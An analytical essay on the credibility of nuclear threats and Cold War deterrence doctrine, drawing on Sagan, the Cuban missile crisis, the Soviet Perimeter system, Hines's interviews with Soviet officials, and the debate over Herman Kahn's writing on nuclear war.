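Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, examined the risk of making a threat believable. The United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, and its officials hinted that it might answer an attack with such weapons by using nuclear ones. According to Sagan, an adversary judging these hints would consider the American interests at stake, the damage the United States would suffer in return, the president's general reputation, the legitimacy of a nuclear response, and the reputation the president would lose by not following through. The adversary can estimate the first four without an announcement, and knows that leaders have reason to exaggerate, so an announcement should change only the last. It deters by making the president more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails, which Sagan called the commitment trap.

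His main example is the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba, and he warned them again nine days later. But Soviet leaders had already decided to send the missiles, so the warnings came too late to prevent the deployment. In October he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. In his speech of 22 October, he also promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere. That promise increased the pressure on him to start a general nuclear war even if a missile was fired by accident.

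The recordings of Kennedy's meetings are good evidence that he felt bound by his September warning, but they can't show that he would have tolerated the missiles without it, since he had other reasons to want them out. Sagan also concedes that nobody can measure how often the trap would lead to nuclear use, because no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

A believable threat can still fail if an adversary thinks his attack is too small to trigger the response, or expects to hide who carried it out. A threat can even make the forbidden attack more likely. Saddam Hussein, fearing that a nuclear strike would kill him in Baghdad, appears to have authorised a special missile unit to use chemical and biological weapons if that happened. On 28 January 1991, American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked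 Washington whether it had been nuclear. If the Iraqi unit had thought it was nuclear, it might have attacked in retaliation.

Sagan's critics doubt that leaders lose as much by backing down as he assumes. In an exchange of letters with him, *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, the political scientist Susan Martin argued that a state damages its reputation by failing to punish an attack, but not by punishing it with means other than those it threatened. By this argument, a president who answered a chemical attack with a devastating conventional campaign would keep his reputation for following through.

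Researchers later tested the domestic side of the argument on about 1,000 Americans. In their fictional crisis, North Korea attacks Okinawa with chemical weapons and kills more than 2,000 people, despite a warning from the president. If he had only hinted at nuclear retaliation, responding without nuclear weapons did not measurably reduce his support compared with having made no threat. If he had explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation, his approval fell. But respondents who had read the vague threat approved still less when he did use nuclear weapons. This is evidence that public opinion doesn't force a leader to carry out a threat, at least a vague one. Kennedy's warnings were vague too, yet he felt bound by them. A leader is bound by his own belief about the consequences of backing down, which may be wrong.

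Reiter objects more broadly that states mostly refuse to tie their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let its members stay out of a war, and none of Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe to force a later president to fight. He allows for exceptions, including President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Reiter's evidence concerns what leaders do, while Fearon's model shows what would serve them well if they knew the costs precisely. If Reiter is right, most published doctrines include a way out, and a careful rival will look for it.

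### The case for leaving the response vague

Governments that want to deter without committing themselves to a particular response often leave their intentions unclear. American officials called this "calculated ambiguity". In 1998 the defense secretary, William Cohen, said that uncertainty about nuclear weapons kept any adversary who might use chemical or biological weapons "unsure of what our response would be". The policy also leaves a president free to choose a milder response.

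The best-known success credited to nuclear ambiguity is doubtful. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. In public he left the matter open, and his secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately led Iraq's foreign minister to think a nuclear response was possible. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and its former head of military intelligence later said that fear of American nuclear retaliation was the reason. Sagan points out that Iraqi officials had reasons to say this, since it sounded better than admitting that their leaders feared for their own lives. Baker had also threatened to remove the regime. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein warned against chemical and biological attack, destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorism, and Iraq did the last two anyway.

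Sagan argues that a threat deters only to the extent that the adversary expects the president to feel bound by it, so a vague threat cannot have the full deterrent effect without the risk of binding the president. He also objects that in practice officials don't keep the threat vague. In 1991 the Marine commander in the Gulf, Walter Boomer, told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made it up. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters it was American policy to use nuclear weapons against "rogue states" that used weapons of mass destruction. Sagan wanted the government to promise a devastating conventional response instead. He accepted that this would give up some deterrence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the nuclear hint would have prevented an attack,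 which we can't tell from the Gulf War.

### A doomsday machine that nobody announced

Vagueness hides part of a commitment from the rival, and hiding all of it removes the deterrent effect. Suppose the leader in the worked example makes the strong pledge in secret. The rival still thinks the protector would lose 4 by yielding and 6 by going to war, so he expects it to yield and attacks. The protector, bound by its pledge, fights and loses 6, having taken on the full risk of commitment without any deterrent benefit.

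Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, shows the mistake of keeping a threat secret. The strategist Herman Kahn had described an imaginary "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy humanity if an enemy attacked, and had rejected it because nobody could control it. In the film, the Soviet Union has built one but not yet announced it when an American general launches an unauthorised attack. Strangelove complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, applied this line to a real Soviet system called Perimeter.

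*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how the Soviet launch system Perimeter worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff could activate it by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlocked the country's missiles. If equipment at the station then detected both nuclear explosions nearby and a loss of contact with the general staff, it could launch special rockets that would transmit launch commands to the missile fields during a flight of about 30 minutes. Crews at the missile sites would not have to do anything.

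In the Soviet Perimeter system, a small team at the station still had to carry out some of the launch steps. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as passing launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Soviet officials also considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, according to the journalist David Hoffman in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* Perimeter thus kept a human decision that the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* lacked. This fits Reiter's view that leaders avoid binding themselves completely.

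The record of who knew about Perimeter is incomplete. Blair writes that American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984, in which one missile relayed the launch order to another 40 minutes later, and that it seemed unremarkable. He doesn't say when anyone in Washington understood the test's purpose, though by 1993 American officials could corroborate key details for him. Hoffman says the United States knew nothing about Perimeter. In 2009 James Woolsey, who was CIA director when Blair's article appeared, told a *Wired* reporter that he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than to build such a thing. His surprise proves little, since he may not have been free to say what he knew. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that American leaders took Perimeter into account during the Cold War, so it can hardly have deterred them.

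Hoffman and others told ABC News that Soviet officials kept the system secret because they feared the United States would try to disable it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another explanation from *Wired*. According to Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system, it was meant to restrain Moscow's own leaders. If they knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they would be under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Only Moscow needed to know about the system for this to work, which would explain the secrecy. But this explanation comes from people who had worked on the system and might prefer to remember it as a safeguard.

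Schwartz and Horowitz tested what announcing such a system might achieve. In 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its troops. Some read that Putin would make the decision, and others that a computer would. The second group thought nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed such NATO attacks, compared with 11 per cent of the first group. The researchers had told everyone that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. A real government would have to persuade its rival that the order existed without revealing enough for the rival to sabotage the system. Two later versions of the experiment, one of them with 117 members of Parliament, gave weaker and less consistent support for these findings.

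### What an author without a state can do

Kahn could describe a doomsday machine in a book, but only a government could have built one and bound itself with it. The same applies to every move in Schelling's theory. An essayist who writes that the United States will bomb a rival's laboratory has made no threat, because he can't order the bombing. If no bombs fall, his reputation as a forecaster suffers, but yielding is no worse for the president than it was before the essay. Essays that set red lines for AI projects don't bind a government either, unless it adopts the lines as its own.

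An author can still argue that yielding would hurt a government more than its rival supposes, or propose a pledge to officials who can make it. Readers may also mistake the author for someone who speaks for the state. Sagan found that newspapers in America and abroad reported stray remarks by officials as if they were policy, and he argued that a president could feel bound by such remarks if he thought others had taken them as his promises. Sagan was writing about serving officials, but a well-connected adviser or a recently retired general could plausibly cause the same confusion.

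An author can weaken a commitment more easily than strengthen one. Baker published his memoirs in 1995, and Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, published theirs in 1998. All three had left office, and they wrote that they had not intended to use nuclear weapons when they hinted at doing so in 1991. Sagan expected this to push later presidents towards more explicit threats, because an adversary who had read the memoirs would take another vague threat for a bluff.

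## Did public nuclear doctrine change what the other side believed?

If publishing a strategy can help make it true, the official nuclear declarations of the Cold War should be the most likely cases, because the governments making them owned the weapons. A declaration has this effect only if the rival believes it and changes its plans as a result. Soviet leaders noticed most of the American declarations, but they seem to have believed few of them in the sense the Americans intended, and there is little sign that they built or aimed their weapons differently because of them. American war plans also often did not match what American officials had announced.

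### The Soviet witnesses

Much of the evidence about how the Soviets read American nuclear doctrine comes from one project. Between about 1990 and 1994, John Hines, an American analyst of Soviet strategy, interviewed people who had planned, built and commanded the Soviet nuclear forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compiles 40 interview records from 22 Soviet officers, missile specialists, Party staff and analysts, along with interviews of seven American officials. Thirteen of the 40 records come from two men, General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff and the analyst Vitalii Tsygichko.

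Many of the Soviet witnesses distrusted their interviewer, and several disliked tape recorders, so some records rest on notes or on a summary the interviewer wrote from memory. Some of the events they recalled had happened more than 30 years earlier, and generals who had lost arguments to the arms industry held grudges. The witnesses also contradicted one another. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, dismissed a KGB defector's story of a war scare in 1983 as a self-serving invention. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, remembered the period as the tensest since the Cuban missile crisis.

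Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), used the same interviews as the study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hines tried repeatedly to see Soviet defence archives from after 1960 and failed. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, doubted its finding that the arms industry had largely set the size of Soviet forces (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). The list of Soviet interviewees also includes no career diplomats, which matters for the question of what Moscow learned from American theory.

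### Massive retaliation

When Dulles announced massive retaliation in January 1954, he said the United States would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing" (reprinted in Time's *The New Focus*, 1954). He wanted Moscow to conclude that it could lose more than it gained from aggression anywhere. In a later speech, which Time excerpted, he said the will to retaliate had to be clear enough for potential aggressors to count on it.

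Dulles was also speaking to taxpayers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*, Eisenhower believed the Soviet Union hoped to bankrupt America through local wars, and Dulles offered the nuclear threat as a cheaper alternative to keeping armies abroad, though he never mentioned nuclear weapons directly.

Within ten weeks, Dulles's own side had blurred the message. *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a March 1954 commentary reprinted by Teaching American History, describes Vice President Nixon defending the doctrine, the defense secretary playing it down, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs explaining it away, and Eisenhower saying that it wasn't new. When Congress and the allies asked who would decide on instant retaliation, the commentary adds, they were assured that it would need their consent. The Army and Navy insisted that conventional weapons were still necessary,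 and Dulles conceded that any response would depend on the facts. These concessions calmed audiences at home and in Europe, but also gave Moscow reason to think the response would be neither instant nor massive.

It is hard to establish how much of this mattered in Moscow. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, and soon had to take it back. He may have been thinking of hydrogen bombs at least as much as of Dulles's doctrine. By the 1960s the official Soviet position was itself a kind of massive retaliation, since Moscow said it would answer any nuclear attack on its territory, forces or allies with everything it had.

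Hines's witnesses gave a technical explanation for what looks like imitation. Early Soviet missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads, by which time an American attack would have arrived. The General Staff therefore planned to strike first if it saw the Americans preparing to attack. It would probably have made the same plan whatever Dulles had said.

### McNamara invites Moscow to spare cities

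Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in June 1962 that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". He wanted to give Moscow a reason to spare American cities, since the United States would keep weapons in reserve that could still destroy Soviet cities.

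A plan to spare cities in a nuclear war needs the enemy's cooperation. Each government would have had a reason to keep sparing cities if it expected the other to do the same. Few official documents describe self-fulfilling publication as openly as a declassified Pentagon paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*. It stated that the success of a controlled response "depends in great measure on informing potential enemies" of American capabilities and intentions, partly to induce them to plan in the same way.

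The Soviet Union was in no position to accept the no-cities doctrine. Suppose one side has 1,000 missiles and the other has 50. The stronger side can fire 200 at the weaker side's launchers and still threaten every city with the remaining 800. If the weaker side fires its 50 at launchers, its enemy still has at least about 900, and it has nothing left to bargain with. Its one useful threat is against cities, which it would have to give up under the doctrine. A plan to destroy the enemy's weapons also works best for whoever fires first, so Soviet planners had reason to see it as preparation for a surprise attack.

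The real imbalance in 1962 was less extreme, but it also favored the United States. Akhromeev told Hines that the Soviet Union could not have retaliated massively against an American attack that year, and that neither side had the control systems for selective strikes until the 1970s. According to Hines, Soviet planners in the 1960s intended to explode warheads at ground level on about 80 per cent of their American targets to spread as much radioactive contamination as possible. Danilevich said that even in the mid-1970s they would have aimed a retaliatory strike at cities.

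Americans and Europeans didn't much like the doctrine either. McNamara had presented a version of it to NATO ministers in Athens that May, as part of a plan to replace massive retaliation with a more flexible response. He recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe* that it was controversial. After the Ann Arbor speech, the public feared that limited war would make nuclear use more likely, and McNamara soon stopped stressing the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011).

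The war plans changed more slowly than the speeches. The first version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US master plan for nuclear war, listed 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its 16 options differed according to how much warning the Americans had, from launching the forces on alert at once to launching everything after 28 hours. In 1962 the plans moved towards what McNamara had declared, when the next version, SIOP-63, allowed up to 4,000 courses of action, including attacks on fewer targets. Burr and Savranskaya say that SIOP-63 then shaped American planning until the mid-1970s, long after McNamara had started describing American strategy in other terms.

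In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara recalled concluding within months of taking office that NATO should never use nuclear weapons first, and telling his president so in late 1963. He could not say this publicly, because NATO's public strategy for defending Europe relied on the threat of first use. If his memory is accurate, one of the officials responsible for that threat thought carrying it out would be suicide, and Moscow had no means of knowing.

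### The lecture at Glassboro

By 1967 McNamara was promoting a different doctrine, assured destruction. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* traces the idea to *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), in which the strategist Bernard Brodie and his academic co-authors argued that neither country could feel safe unless an atomic attack by one was certain to bring a devastating reply from the other. It describes McNamara as setting out to convert both the American and the Soviet leaderships. He took the idea to the Soviet premier in person.

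His immediate concern was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Suppose 200 warheads can destroy a country, and the country then builds defences that stop half the warheads aimed at it. Its rival now needs 400 to be sure of the same result. If the rival builds the extra 200, both governments have spent a great deal and are as vulnerable as before. If it can't, it may fear that an enemy who can survive retaliation will be tempted to attack.

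McNamara explained this to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, over lunch at the US-Soviet summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 25 June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". By McNamara's later account, Kosygin was angry and insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral.

In September McNamara made the case to a wider public in San Francisco, in a speech drafted by Morton Halperin, according to *Assured Destruction* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019). McNamara said the United States had to be able to absorb the heaviest attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's defences drove the other to build more missiles. He then announced that the United States would deploy a limited missile defence of its own, which he justified mainly by the danger from China (Department of Defense, *McNamara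 Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

The contradiction in McNamara's speech came partly from his other audiences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a much larger system. According to a State Department summary of the declassified record, they cited an ambiguous Soviet installation, the Tallinn system, as proof of hostile intent. It later turned out to be weak and posed no major threat. McNamara was arguing with his own generals as much as with Kosygin, and a Soviet reader had to work out which parts of the speech were meant for whom.

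Internal documents show that a Soviet planner who took assured destruction for the whole of American strategy would have been mistaken. In a draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara wrote that American forces should deter an attack and, if deterrence failed, limit the damage to America and its allies. Limiting damage means destroying enemy weapons before they can be fired. The SIOP-63 war plan also included an option to strike first on unequivocal warning that a Soviet or Chinese attack was coming.

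### What Moscow did next

Two years after Glassboro, the Soviet leaders moved some way towards McNamara's position. At a meeting of the Defense Council in July 1969, they chose to build missiles that could survive an attack and hit back, rather than many vulnerable ones. One participant, the missile-institute director Iurii Mozzhorin, told Hines that the meeting in effect adopted deterrence as doctrine. Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, won the argument. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev depended on him for advice about strategy. A former deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kornienko, credited Keldysh with stopping Soviet plans for a large missile defence almost single-handedly. In 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited such defences.

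None of the witnesses Hines quotes attributes this change to McNamara. The Soviets had their own research, and in June 1968 Mozzhorin's institute had shown the defence ministry that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or second.

The Soviets adopted less of American doctrine than the Americans hoped. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union never regarded its own vulnerability as desirable, and Tsygichko said that planners never even examined mutual assured destruction as a condition they might accept. The Soviets kept trying to limit the damage they would suffer, and several witnesses said they pursued superiority until about 1985.

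American declarations also failed to persuade the Soviet witnesses that America was merely deterring. Nearly all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, a view they had reached partly by studying satellite photographs. Soviet tests in the mid-1960s showed that a warhead exploding at ground level within a kilometre of a missile silo would very probably disable it, and that one warhead could disable two silos less than two kilometres apart. American silos stood fairly close together and had thin covers. Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had run similar tests, and concluded that nobody expecting an attack would build silos that way. For the next two decades they called American land-based missiles "first-strike weapons" in their internal papers.

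The inference was reasonable but probably wrong. The Americans planned air bursts because they wanted damage that satellites could confirm, so they had judged the danger to their own silos differently.

Americans also misread Soviet hardware, taking the great number and variety of missiles as a sign of aggressive strategy. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Party's defence-industry department, told Hines about a factory director who asked the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, and the director replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" The story weakens the rule Schelling applied when he treated Soviet spending on conventional aircraft as better evidence of Soviet expectations than Soviet doctrine was. Building weapons costs more than publishing doctrine, but spending shows what a government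 expects only if the people who hold that expectation also control the budget.

It also suggests that McNamara was roughly half right about action and reaction. According to Hines, the Soviet Union copied American technology, including missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads, but domestic reasons largely determined how many missiles it built. He concluded that Soviet nuclear building was "relatively unresponsive" to American actions and pronouncements. An essay in *Watching the Bear*, a collection published by the CIA, argues instead that American assessments, and the policies that followed from them, helped shape the threat they were assessing.

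### Limited options and the threat to the Kremlin

McNamara's successors found that assured destruction raised the same doubt that massive retaliation had, whether any president would begin a suicidal war to save a European ally. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried that Soviet leaders were coming to see American tactical weapons in Europe as separate from the long-range arsenal, and to think that a war there might leave America untouched. In January 1974 he announced that the president would have options for small nuclear strikes on military targets. He told Hines that he had deliberately backed away from mutual assured destruction in public so that Soviet leaders would again see the two arsenals as linked.

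Soviet commanders didn't accept that a nuclear war could stay small. Batenin recalled that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, opposed any talk of limited nuclear war because it might lead NATO to think the Soviet Union would fight one, and so make NATO likelier to start it. Ogarkov therefore tried to maintain that any nuclear use would become massive. This position was also meant for NATO, and it would help keep the peace as long as NATO believed it. Ogarkov seems to have believed it himself, but Soviet leaders had not fully committed to it. Several witnesses said that if the Americans had hit one or two minor installations on Soviet territory, the leadership would have decided only then how to respond. Akhromeev was more willing than Ogarkov to consider selected strikes.

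Schlesinger argued that Soviet disbelief in limited nuclear war helped his announcement of limited options deter Moscow. Because Soviet leaders expected any limited American strike to grow into all-out war, he reasoned, the options made an attack on Europe look more dangerous.

The same disbelief would have been dangerous in a real war, because a president who expected a limited reply could have ordered a small strike and received a very large one in return. Batenin doubted that the Soviet Union would have tried to limit its reply if it had detected NATO preparing even a few launches, since launching any strike in time would have been hard enough.

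Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980, had a similar purpose. American officials believed that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the structures of the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe. They selectively targeted all three and leaked the substance of the directive so that Moscow would know. Politburo members themselves were far down the list of targets.

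Hines's witnesses had believed the directive was a plan to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise first strike. They remembered the German attack of June 1941, and in the early 1980s the United States placed missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command posts with very little warning. A plan to destroy the Soviet government if it started a war would have many of the same targets as a plan to start a war by destroying it, so Soviet leaders could not tell from a leaked target list which one the Americans intended.

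Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching missiles after the leadership's death, originated well before 1980, so the directive reinforced a fear that already existed. Kataev said that designers began work on its command missiles in the mid-1960s and that the missiles were operational by the mid-to-late 1970s. Other sources suggest a later date for the finished system.

### The Soviet promise

In June 1982, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the United Nations a pledge from Brezhnev that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Many Western Europeans were then protesting against the new American missiles, and NATO still refused to make the same promise, so the pledge was addressed to NATO's voters as well as its generals.

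The interviews partly support it. Akhromeev and others said that the Soviet Union never intended to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Brezhnev had renounced pre-emption (striking to forestall an attack that seems imminent) in about 1980 or 1981. But Hines concluded that the military never fully gave it up. Batenin described plans from the late 1970s and 1980s in which Soviet forces would monitor NATO's nuclear communications for a release order and strike first with nuclear weapons if they detected one. The interviewers distinguished this from a first strike because NATO would already have decided to fire. But if Moscow had misunderstood NATO's preparations, a NATO commander could not have told the two apart.

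Promising not to use nuclear weapons first also suited Soviet planners. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that nuclear weapons would hinder its own operations in Europe. One model predicted that using a fifth of the weapons in the region would throw up millions of tons of toxic material and make military operations impossible. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had stronger conventional forces than NATO, and by the mid-1980s the General Staff thought it might reach the English Channel without a massive nuclear war. A promise is easier to believe when it serves the promiser's interests, but this one did little to reassure NATO, which relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were much reduced.

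### A fact or a lesson?

The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Amir Lupovici hold that deterrence worked partly because both sides learned its theory. Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, held that mutual vulnerability was a fact regardless of what anyone wrote. If Jervis was right, we would expect Soviet leaders to have been cautious even while they rejected American ideas. We would expect them to have drawn, at some point, a conclusion that the weapons alone did not force on them if Adler and Lupovici were right.

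Most of the episodes support Jervis. McNamara's 1962 invitation failed because the balance of forces gave Moscow no reason to accept it. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was far better armed, and officers who rejected mutual assured destruction as a theory wanted just as much to avoid a nuclear war. Brezhnev feared one without any prompting from American doctrine. At an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that a hypothetical American attack had killed 80 million of their citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of their industry. Danilevich remembered Brezhnev turning pale when asked to press a button that would launch the response. Brezhnev asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

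Danilevich called mutual destruction a theoretical conclusion rather than a fact, because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched or would do enough damage. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile specialist, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles, while another institute estimated 10 per cent. But the Soviet Union had roughly 1,500 long-range land-based missiles in the 1970s, so 2 per cent would have been about 30 and 10 per cent about 150. Even 30 missiles could have destroyed many American cities, and a president couldn't have counted on the lower estimate being right, so Jervis's position still holds up fairly well.

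Missile defence best supports Adler and Lupovici's argument. Kosygin knew in 1967 that American missiles could destroy his country, and he naturally concluded that he should try to stop them. It takes a theory to conclude that both sides would be safer without large defences, and by 1972 his government had signed a treaty consistent with that theory. Adler stresses the part that scientists played in spreading such ideas, and in Moscow a scientist, Keldysh, did the persuading. But cost and technical difficulty would also have counted against a large system, and the interviews suggest that Keldysh opposed arms racing because he thought it wasteful and unrealistic.

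Soviet negotiators may well have learned American theory without the General Staff doing so. Raymond Garthoff, an American who took part in the arms talks, relied on Soviet publications and conversations with Soviet diplomats, and concluded that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. Hines relied on officers, designers and Party staff, and concluded that the leaders had not accepted vulnerability. The diplomats called the Soviet policy *sderzhivanie*, or deterrence, while the head of the missile forces' research institute told Hines that military experts avoided the word and spoke of "not allowing" the United States to think it could attack safely.

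Keldysh's papers from 1967 to 1969 might show whether McNamara's argument, or a similar one from American scientists, had reached him before the Defense Council met. When Hines did his research, Soviet strategic documents from after 1963 were still almost entirely closed to researchers.

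## Did public writing about fighting a nuclear war make such a war more thinkable?

Most readers of American nuclear strategy were Americans. While officials tried to teach deterrence to Moscow, critics at home feared that books and articles on how to fight, survive and perhaps win a nuclear war would make such a war more thinkable and therefore more likely. The writing would then be self-fulfilling in a way its authors had not intended.

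"Thinkable" is vague, but some of its meanings can be checked against evidence. If nuclear war becomes more thinkable to the public, more people should tell pollsters they would approve of using the weapons. If it becomes more thinkable to officials, they should write plans for winning such a war and pay for what it needs, such as shelters and missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles. If it becomes more thinkable to leaders in a crisis, they should be more likely to prepare or order a nuclear attack. These can change separately, since a president may refuse to use nuclear weapons even when most voters would approve.

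### Surviving and winning

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes of a nuclear war for the United States. In the mildest, 2 million Americans died and the economy recovered in a year. With 20 million dead, recovery took 10 years, and with 160 million dead, it took a century. He called these "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

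Kahn argued that if 20 million deaths are much better than 160 million, a government should pay for shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles that could reduce the number. He also thought these preparations would make American threats to defend allies more believable.

Kahn defended public writing about nuclear war in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He wrote that the Victorians' refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped it continue, and that refusing to discuss nuclear war would likewise leave the danger in place and officials unprepared for it. Some readers were grateful for the book. Nicoll, in *Courtship Doctrine*, recalls being a teenager in the Cold War and preferring an author who thought rationally about nuclear war to a world that seemed to be experimenting blindly.

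Kahn went on to found the Hudson Institute, where Colin Gray later made the case for planning to win. In *Nuclear strategy* (1979), Gray argued that if deterrence failed, a president would have to surrender or fight on without a clear strategy. Many officials in Washington thought nobody could survive a nuclear war, and in *Victory is Possible*, Gray and Payne (1980) complained that this belief was distorting defence planning so badly that it was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. The mechanism resembles Merton's bank, because planners who think defences are useless don't build them, and people then die for lack of them.

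Gray and Payne wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* takes this to mean up to 100 million American deaths. Gray and Payne argued that a president could not credibly threaten a nuclear war that would kill that many Americans. They expected strikes on Soviet forces and defences at home to keep American casualties to about 20 million.

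### What the critics thought it did to readers

The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder", according to *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The editor of *Scientific American* declined Kahn's offer of an article in reply, saying it was more profitable to think about the thinkable. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb project, was less hostile to the subject. In *Agonising Misappraisal*, Peierls (1961) agreed that people shrink from thinking about nuclear weapons and said a reader would open Kahn's book hoping for enlightenment.

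Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and game theorist, offered an explanation in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) of how a reader would come to favour war, which outrage at Kahn's tone doesn't provide. To calculate the best strategy, an analyst takes the conflict and each side's aims as given and puts numbers on the outcomes. The calculation leaves out whether the two sides have to be enemies and whether anyone may kill millions of people for any purpose. Rapoport feared that people who reasoned this way would stop asking such questions.

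In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that nuclear strategists passed off political and moral assumptions as scientific results. Kahn's recovery times, for example, depend on survivors going back to work and obeying a government much as before, which no calculation could establish. A reader who took the numbers for science might think a war more survivable than anyone had reason to believe.

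Carol Cohn gathered the most direct evidence. In the summer of 1984 she attended a workshop on nuclear strategy, then spent a year among strategists at a university centre. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes the experience. The men she met were likeable and often humane. They spoke of "clean bombs" and "collateral damage", and treated her as ignorant until she learned to speak as they did. She enjoyed speaking this way, but the language had no word for peace. The nearest term, "strategic stability", referred to the balance of weapons.

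In one discussion, strategists concluded that a country launching a first strike would end up worse off than its victim because it would have fewer missiles left. They counted weapons and left out the victim's devastated cities. Cohn also noticed that she became less afraid of nuclear war as she joined more of these conversations.

Rapoport had predicted roughly this, but it is one person's account of herself, and being less frightened of a war doesn't necessarily make someone readier to start one. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, later confirmed her description of how strategists talked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes him on the "abstract and cold-blooded theorizing of an eerily academic nature". Cohn herself doubted that the language drove policy and suggested it might be an "ideological curtain" hiding the real reasons for decisions. If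 so, changing how strategists wrote would have little effect on government policy.

### What officials planned and paid for

Officials were thinking about nuclear victory long before Kahn published. In 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper, said that atomic weapons probably gave the United States enough force "to open the road to victory in a long war". It also said that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that the war was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024). A year before Kahn's book, his RAND colleagues Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* whether the prospect of relatively small damage, "say, 10 million Russian dead", would deter Moscow.

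The military finished the first SIOP, its master plan for nuclear war, in December 1960, the month Kahn's book came out. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs, when asked by the White House, estimated the plan would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Kahn thought such a plan senseless and reportedly told Air Force officers that they had a "wargasm" instead of a war plan.

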